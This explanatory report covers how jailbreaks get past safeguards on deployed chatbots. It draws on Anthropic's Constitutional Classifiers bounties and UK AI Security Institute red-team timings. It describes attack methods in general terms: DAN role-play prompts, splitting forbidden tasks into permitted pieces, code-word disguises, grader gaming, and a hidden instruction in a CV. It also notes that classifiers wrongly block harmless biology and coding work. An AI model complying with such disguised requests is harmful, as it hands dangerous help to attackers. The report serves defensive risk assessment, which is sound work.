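# Residual risk from new jailbreaks in deployed chatbots, and what scheduled red-team exercises can do about it

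## What a jailbreak is and why some risk remains after every fix

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets past this training and any other safeguards around the model, so that it helps anyway. Usually the user wraps the forbidden request in other text, such as a role for the model to play or a fictional setting. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the result as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the wording even though the harmful intent stays the same.

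Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that a developer can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it, but that researchers keep finding others. The operator (the company that runs the chatbot for users, often the developer itself) therefore always carries some risk from unreported jailbreaks. It has to judge how large that risk is and how much of it a round of testing every few months would uncover.

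### Universal, narrow and novel jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work on only one question, while others, often called universal, work on nearly anything. Definitions of "universal" vary. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term when the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, requires only that the jailbreak unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires the technique to succeed on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain of misuse. A technique that works on 80% of hacking requests and on nothing else is therefore universal under the leaderboard's definition but a doubtful case under CNAS's. One that works 60% of the time misses the leaderboard's threshold, though it may be almost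 as useful to an attacker who can retry. A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore means little unless readers know which definition the testers used.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or a few. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to do something its safeguards block only as a precaution. Not everyone agrees that a minor bypass counts as a jailbreak. After a well-known hacker posted apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. Operators do better to judge how severe a bypass is separately from whether it is a jailbreak, because a bypass that yields nothing dangerous still reveals a gap that someone else may use to get something worse.

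A novel jailbreak uses a technique that does not appear in the data the developer used to train or test the safeguards. It can be universal or narrow. Novelty matters because past test results are least informative about jailbreaks of this kind.

Jailbreaking also differs from prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third party and the user is the victim rather than the attacker. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. The underlying weakness is similar to the one behind jailbreaks. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, with no firm internal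 boundary between them. David C concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, and that designers should limit what the model can do in response to text from strangers. That advice helps less against jailbreaks, because the answer itself is often the danger.

### One request through a deployed chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Several safeguards are meant to stop the chatbot from giving a useful answer.

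Refusal training comes first, before users reach the model. It stops most plain harmful requests, but not all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of the model without its production classifiers, using harmful single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the prompts when it had no standing instructions from an operator, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site, where such instructions are in place. The grading was deliberately strict and marked down many answers that discouraged the harmful act but included procedural detail. Still, without operator instructions, about one plain request in nineteen got something objectionable with no jailbreak involved. Reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed limits it had already set as a conversation went on, and that it was somewhat more open than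 its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate.

The next safeguard is classifiers, separate models that check the traffic. An input classifier examines the request. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 work in two stages. A small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable model. Input classifiers miss requests that look innocent. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks, and in 10 of them the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's rules allow individually.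 The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim. Four of the 10 sessions produced a working exploit, but in each case a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have managed about as much alone.

If the request passes, the model writes an answer, which an output classifier can check. The classifier catches disguised requests whose answers are plainly dangerous, but it misses an answer that becomes harmful only when the user combines it with others.

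The operator also keeps logs. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purpose is to catch novel attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Logs make cross-conversation monitoring possible, which means looking for patterns over many conversations or accounts. But by the time an analyst notices the pattern, the user may already have the answer.

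Finally, the operator can ban the account or take a milder step against it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Account-level measures don't stop a user who has not yet aroused suspicion, or one who comes back under a new name.

Refusal training and a classifier miss some of the same attacks, because a task split into harmless-looking pieces can get past any layer that checks one piece at a time. If each layer stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would get through both if their misses were independent, but more would get through when the misses overlap.

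### Why a fix leaves other jailbreaks open

Early fixes to ChatGPT made known jailbreaks work much less often but did not stop them all. In 2023 users passed around a prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told the model to play a character free of its rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, including DAN and its variants, that people had shared online over the preceding year. They ran 55 prompts from the largest families against three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The average attack success rate, the share of forbidden questions that got a real answer, was 0.685 for the March version, 0.671 for June and 0.103 for November.

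The repair was successful against those exact prompts, although the best one still worked 47.7% of the time, and small changes to a tenth of its words brought it back to 85.7%. Three less popular prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any changes. The new version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question was wrapped in one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. It seems to have responded to a prompt's resemblance to known prompts, since it stopped a harmless sum and let through a reworded attack.

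Safeguards behave like this because nobody fully specifies what is allowed and what is forbidden. A developer supplies examples, and training fits a boundary to them that is reliable for similar inputs and less reliable for different ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) cites two causes that Wei and colleagues named in 2023. The first is competing objectives. The same training teaches a model both to refuse and to follow instructions, and a prompt can set one against the other. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

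Two experiments show how local the protection can be. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to refuse three kinds of unfinished harmful prompt, most of the other kinds tested became more effective. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) held the training run fixed and changed only the safety examples in one stage of training. On 2,000 prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, the two resulting models' weak spots correlated at 0.39, against 0.85 for models from different runs with the same safety examples. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, changing the examples made almost no difference. This is probably because the researchers had removed WildJailbreak's own training examples, which changed the model's refusals mainly on prompts similar to the missing data. The test covered one data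 recipe and three base models, so the figures may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But adding a newly reported jailbreak to the training data is the same kind of change, so its effect should be similarly local.

A developer also cannot add training examples for every possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can receive 10^100 different inputs of only 20 pieces each. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the examples in any training set. David C points out that blocking known bad phrases has the same limitation, because an attacker can always rephrase.

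Developers can block more broadly. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It produces false positives, which are harmless requests wrongly flagged. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. After the dispute that took the model offline in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flagged more ordinary coding and debugging work as a result. Classifiers can also make a model more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an earlier classifier system that increased the cost by 23%.

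The trade-off is not fixed, though. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it on new data and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, while checking that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Better examples can reduce both kinds of error for a while, but not to zero, and Anthropic thinks a fully jailbreak-proof model is probably impossible.

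### From a success rate to a risk

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with all the safeguards in place. One can write it as

R = N × p × h × (1 − d)

where N is the number of attempts in some period, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, h the average harm from a success that nobody stops, and d the share of successes that the operator detects in time to prevent the harm.

The following numbers are invented. Chatbot A is a small homework helper with weak safeguards. Chatbot B is a large general service that has strong safeguards and runs on a much more capable model.

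| Per month (invented figures) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Successes | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected in time (d) | 50% | 80% |
| Harm per undetected success (h) | 1 unit | 50 units |
| Residual risk (R) | 100 units | 2,000 units |

B's success rate is 200 times lower than A's, but its risk is 20 times higher. B's operator could halve that risk either by halving the success rate to 0.05% or by raising detection from 80% to 90%, which may be easier.

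The averages can also hide short periods of much higher risk. Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak that raises B's success rate to 10%, and the operator takes three days to fix it. Those three days are the exposure window, the time from when a jailbreak becomes usable to when a fix arrives. Even if the number of attempts does not rise, the month's risk goes from 2,000 units to 21,800. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and tries are independent, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

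Of the four terms, h is the hardest to quantify. Anthropic has proposed scoring cyber jailbreaks on four axes, which fit the formula fairly well. Capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, belongs to h. Breadth raises both the harm and the number of tasks on which an attempt can succeed. Discoverability and ease of weaponisation mostly determine how many people will try and how often they succeed. Capability gain depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

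The harm from each successful jailbreak may well be rising. Jailbreaks have often made a model's answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that this tax shrinks substantially as models become more capable, so an attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards gets closer to its full ability.

Testing mainly helps estimate p, and only for the attacks that the testers thought to try. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain in one layer, but it does not establish N, h or d.

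Companies look for jailbreaks on different timetables. A pre-release test examines a model and its safeguards before the public can use them, as US government evaluators do with some of Anthropic's models. A scheduled red-team exercise is an authorized, time-limited attempt to break the safeguards, which the operator repeats at set intervals or at each release. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they report. Continuous automated testing uses software to attack the safeguards around the clock. Much automated testing replays old jailbreaks to check that they still fail. These regression tests cannot discover new jailbreaks, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also lists new rounds of automated attack.

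## One safeguard tested round after round: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the company published results from a prototype, a public challenge and a redesigned system. Each time, it offered outsiders money to break the classifiers.

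### How the classifiers learn what to block

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is allowed and which is forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, with rules that allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier tends to block harmless chemistry too.

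Language models write most of the classifiers' training examples. A model trained to help but not to refuse writes requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds harmless queries from contractors. To block something new, the company can edit the rules and generate new data.

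The variety in the training data is meant to help the classifiers catch unfamiliar attacks, and to some extent it does. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of transformation, even on attacks using techniques absent from the training set.

The 2025 design had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In training, each answer carries a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

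L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It stabilises training, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far. This matches deployment, where one high score ends the answer.

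### The prototype and the public challenge

For the first round, Anthropic built a deliberately strict prototype and recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Together they worked an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Their task was to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten weapons questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

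An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of technical details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half of that model's score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

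Sharma and colleagues use a 60% success rate to illustrate why partial success may be of little use to an attacker. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers on all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails for a universal jailbreak, because whatever gets the first answer will probably get the others.

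Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grader rather than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through length. The reports therefore overstate how much dangerous help people extracted. But participants also spent less time attacking the classifiers than the total of 4,720 hours suggests, because some of it went into gaming the grader. Only four reports got past the classifiers on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a different verdict.

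One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count it, which is fair in a test of the classifier. It should count for an operator judging residual risk, because the attacker still gets the text.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public site and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content, this time only for chemical weapons, and tested them with automated attacks instead of human attackers. Attacks that succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations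 and within statistical noise. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the same method to the full range of weapons in the human test, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The thousands of hours of human attacks and the 0.38% figure are often cited together, but they come from different systems covering different domains.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration focused on chemical weapons, with eight questions arranged as levels. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, but the company's main figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one level. Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

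Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant who found it had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the attack for other questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It did not publish separate refusal or computing-overhead figures for the version used in the challenge. The timing is the most useful result for anyone planning a short red-team exercise, because if the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had passed every level.

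The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. In production, Anthropic might also change the classifiers or investigate people who kept triggering them, but it did neither that week. The challenge was harder in that participants had only a week, a limit real attackers don't face.

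### What the attacks changed

The most successful participants used role-play, codes and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. Further testing of the 2025 design showed that such disguises worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. The input classifier could miss a request scattered through innocent material, and the output classifier could miss an answer in code words that made sense only alongside the request.

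The jailbreak tax on such disguises varies widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's performance even less.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the redesign that followed. Anthropic first replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but used 50% more compute because a larger model had to read every answer.

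To reduce the cost, the company put a small classifier in front of a large one. The small classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large one. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. With other efficiency improvements, this two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which at each token multiplies the activations Claude already computes by learned weights and adds up the results. In training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it. Some harmful answers begin harmlessly, and because the label covers the whole exchange, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore weighted each position's penalty in proportion to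 exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then count for little, while a high score in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 1/20,000 of what a small separate classifier needs. It also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. In production, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

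Anthropic ran paid red-teaming on each version, again through HackerOne, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. The paper reports the number of queries but not the number of participants. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
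|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers attacked the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, because Anthropic's later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073%. It also shows that the production system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The production system's main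 advantage over the two-stage system is that it uses an eighth as much compute.

The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without blocking anything. It would have refused about one query in 2,000, presumably including some harmful ones.

### Why the rounds do not form one trend

In chronological order, the main human tests found no universal jailbreak in about 4,700 hours, one in 3,700 hours and none in 1,736 hours. These results don't show that the system grew weaker and then stronger, because the conditions differed. The prototype withstood the first test partly because it refused almost half of all requests. The public challenge used a different set of questions, limited to chemical weapons, and gave instant feedback. The tests of the second-generation system again covered the wider range of weapons, but the system was protecting different Claude models.

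Conditions changed even between the rows of the table. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed attackers the old ones along with their grading checklists. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. Better preparation and a higher prize should increase the number of universal jailbreaks. Lower pay for partial success may have discouraged attackers from reporting jailbreaks that answered six or seven questions, though these jailbreaks also count as high-risk. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

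The counts are also small. If high-risk jailbreaks turned up at random at the old design's rate of 13 in 695,000 queries, a test of 198,000 queries would find 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, the average would be 1.7, so the single high-risk jailbreak found against the production system is little evidence that it is harder to break. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate.

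A zero in the table also applies only to the people who took part in the bounty. The bounty recorded no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants seem to have lacked the necessary skill and tools, so more hours from the same people might not have helped. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which is further reason to doubt that a bounty's result can be treated as an upper limit.

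The series does provide evidence of a large improvement against the attackers who took part, on the weapons questions they received. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which only the safeguards changed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype exercise, 14% succeeded against Claude's refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Replayed prompts don't adapt to the safeguards, so these figures leave out what the same people would have tried next. The evidence for the savings in computation is stronger, because those savings don't depend on who took part.

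### The biology safeguards of 2026

The classifiers previously blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry and sent those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said it did so because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The ability is useful in gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus. In the launch system card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly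 help well-resourced attackers.

A capable attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and better jailbreak detection may not solve this problem. Blocking nearly all biology requests helps because the classifier doesn't have to tell the two apart. But it also meant that doctors, students and people asking about their lab results lost access to the stronger model.

The August update to the classifier restored access for most of these users. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company on the new rules, but its announcement gives no red-teaming hours, number of attempts or attack success rate for the new version. The bug bounty it reported at the June launch, which totaled more than 1,000 hours, concerned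 cybersecurity. The January results show that the method can work, but the August classifier draws a different boundary, so an operator can't infer its failure rate from those results without a separate test.

The stakes are higher than in 2025. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the company's tests, an earlier snapshot without refusal training scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. Biology experts who tried the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it at the level of a world-leading specialist.

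Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity. The card lists the classifiers alongside access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and protection against model theft. With all these in place, the company considers the risk of catastrophe from known types of weapon "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

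Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser biology safeguards. For these users, the identity check partly replaces the classifier as a safeguard. Someone who passes the vetting by deception or takes over an approved account may not need a jailbreak, and a red-team exercise that tests only the classifiers would miss that route.

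## Time-limited tests by a government team: the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's bounties depended on whoever signed up, whereas the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, has a red team whose job is to attack AI companies' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both cooperate with it voluntarily. Its testers have taken from ten minutes to a few days to get past a company's safeguards, so their results are a good guide to what skilled people can find in a short exercise.

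### How a test works

The testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on a range of malicious requests and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In one comparison of two systems, though, the institute measured how often the model complied instead of how accurate its answers were, and it cautions that a compliant answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

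OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. GPT-5.6 has a monitor, a separate model that reasons about whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules and blocks it if so. Unlike ordinary users, the institute's testers could read that reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They reported each jailbreak they found to OpenAI, which changed the safeguards in response, and this process was repeated over several rounds.

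For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave the institute the final launch version of its cyber safeguards and let it decide what to try. The testers used manual and automated attacks, and cybersecurity experts probed the system alongside them. The institute described its testing time as compressed, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

The public usually learns the results from a paragraph or two in the developer's system card. Anthropic published the institute's statement about Fable 5, while OpenAI summarised the findings for its models in its own words.

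### Results from December 2025 to July 2026

By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The table lists its main published timings since then. "Agentic" work means long, multi-step tasks in which the model runs commands and uses software tools.

| Published | System and type of request | Expert time | What the jailbreak achieved | Did the institute confirm a fix? |
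|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed system, biology | 10 minutes | Universal, using a publicly known weakness | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Unnamed system released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours | Universal, using a new technique | Not reported |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | 6 hours | Universal, including agentic work | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, hacking | A few hours | Answers to single questions | Not reported |
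| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, hacking | About two more days | Several agentic steps, but only sometimes | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, hacking | Often a few hours each | Universal in every round, including long agentic work | Not for the launch version |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours came after several companies added safety training and real-time monitoring and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, credits this work rather than any general increase in the models' intelligence. In a public attack competition that the institute ran with the security firm Gray Swan, a model's score on the science test GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

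The improvement was also uneven. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but around ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer's best figure may therefore apply to only one well-defended subject. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 also suggest that protection varies by subject. Its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of deliberately difficult biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones, although the two sets may not have been equally hard.

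In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because a defence that judges each exchange alone would struggle to stop such an attack.

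The GPT-5.5 jailbreak, reported in April, worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. Those campaigns used different attacks, so they don't establish whether the institute's six-hour jailbreak still worked at launch.

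Anthropic had said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly did so for long agentic tasks, at least until the launch, but lasted a few hours for single questions. Anthropic had weighted the classifiers' training data towards long tasks because those make widespread abuse possible, and a single answer about a software flaw is much less useful than a model that will carry out the whole attack. But the testers needed only about two more days to extend the single-question jailbreak to some agentic steps, and they were still improving it when the system card came out.

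Another outside partner tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-question requests about hacking. That test alone would have given Anthropic no sign of the weakness that the institute found within hours. Publicly known jailbreaks are static attacks that developers can train against in advance, whereas the institute's testers could adapt to what they saw.

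Anthropic hasn't reported a retest by the institute. Its September system card for Fable 5.1 describes outside red-teaming by Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, but none by the institute.

The GPT-5.6 results are the most worrying of the series because the model was retested and testers found another universal jailbreak in each round. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would have faced little or no jailbreak tax. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

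OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computation on a specialised AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further fixes, though this result covers only that one attack. The institute's testers had inside information that real attackers lack, but their results still show that a large automated search can miss universal jailbreaks that people then find.

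### What time-to-jailbreak measures

Time-to-jailbreak is the amount of expert work needed to find a jailbreak that meets the tester's criterion. It is attractive because it describes how much work an attacker must do. A success rate of 1% could mean that an attacker needs a new idea for every request or that one idea works on everything. Measuring the time needed to find a universal jailbreak distinguishes these cases. But Davies calls time-to-jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and there are several reasons to agree.

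Each published time to find a jailbreak is usually a single observation, so it gives only a rough idea of the average. If testers find jailbreaks at random and at a constant average rate, a first success after six hours is compatible with an average time of anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours (95% confidence interval). An exercise that finds no jailbreaks is also weak reassurance. Under the same assumption, if the average were 40 hours, one expert working a 40-hour week would have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

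The difference between ten minutes and seven hours is probably too large to be luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. However, the institute chose the pair as an example of progress, and the two times measure different work. The testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying an attack that someone else had already published, and the seven hours inventing a new one. If they had published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes, until the company fixed it.

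The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is attacking and with what tools. Anthropic's public bounty for safeguards very similar to Fable 5's drew about 1,000 hours of work and produced no universal jailbreak. Its participants could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply the institute's February technique to a similar system and also found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions. Hours worked by bounty participants and by the institute are not equivalent, so adding them together is misleading.

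Preparation can take far longer than the attack itself. The February technique took months of research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Those months are an obstacle for most attackers, but a time-to-jailbreak measured from when testers first get access to a model excludes them. A falling time-to-jailbreak may also reflect more practised testers rather than weaker safeguards.

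The 2026 results can't be used to extend the 2025 trend because the earlier comparison concerned biology and the later tests concerned hacking, which has more legitimate uses and is harder to block without frustrating ordinary users. The institute also had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks for Fable 5, and it warned that the time it took doesn't measure how robust those safeguards are compared with others. The difference between days for Fable 5 and six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 is safer.

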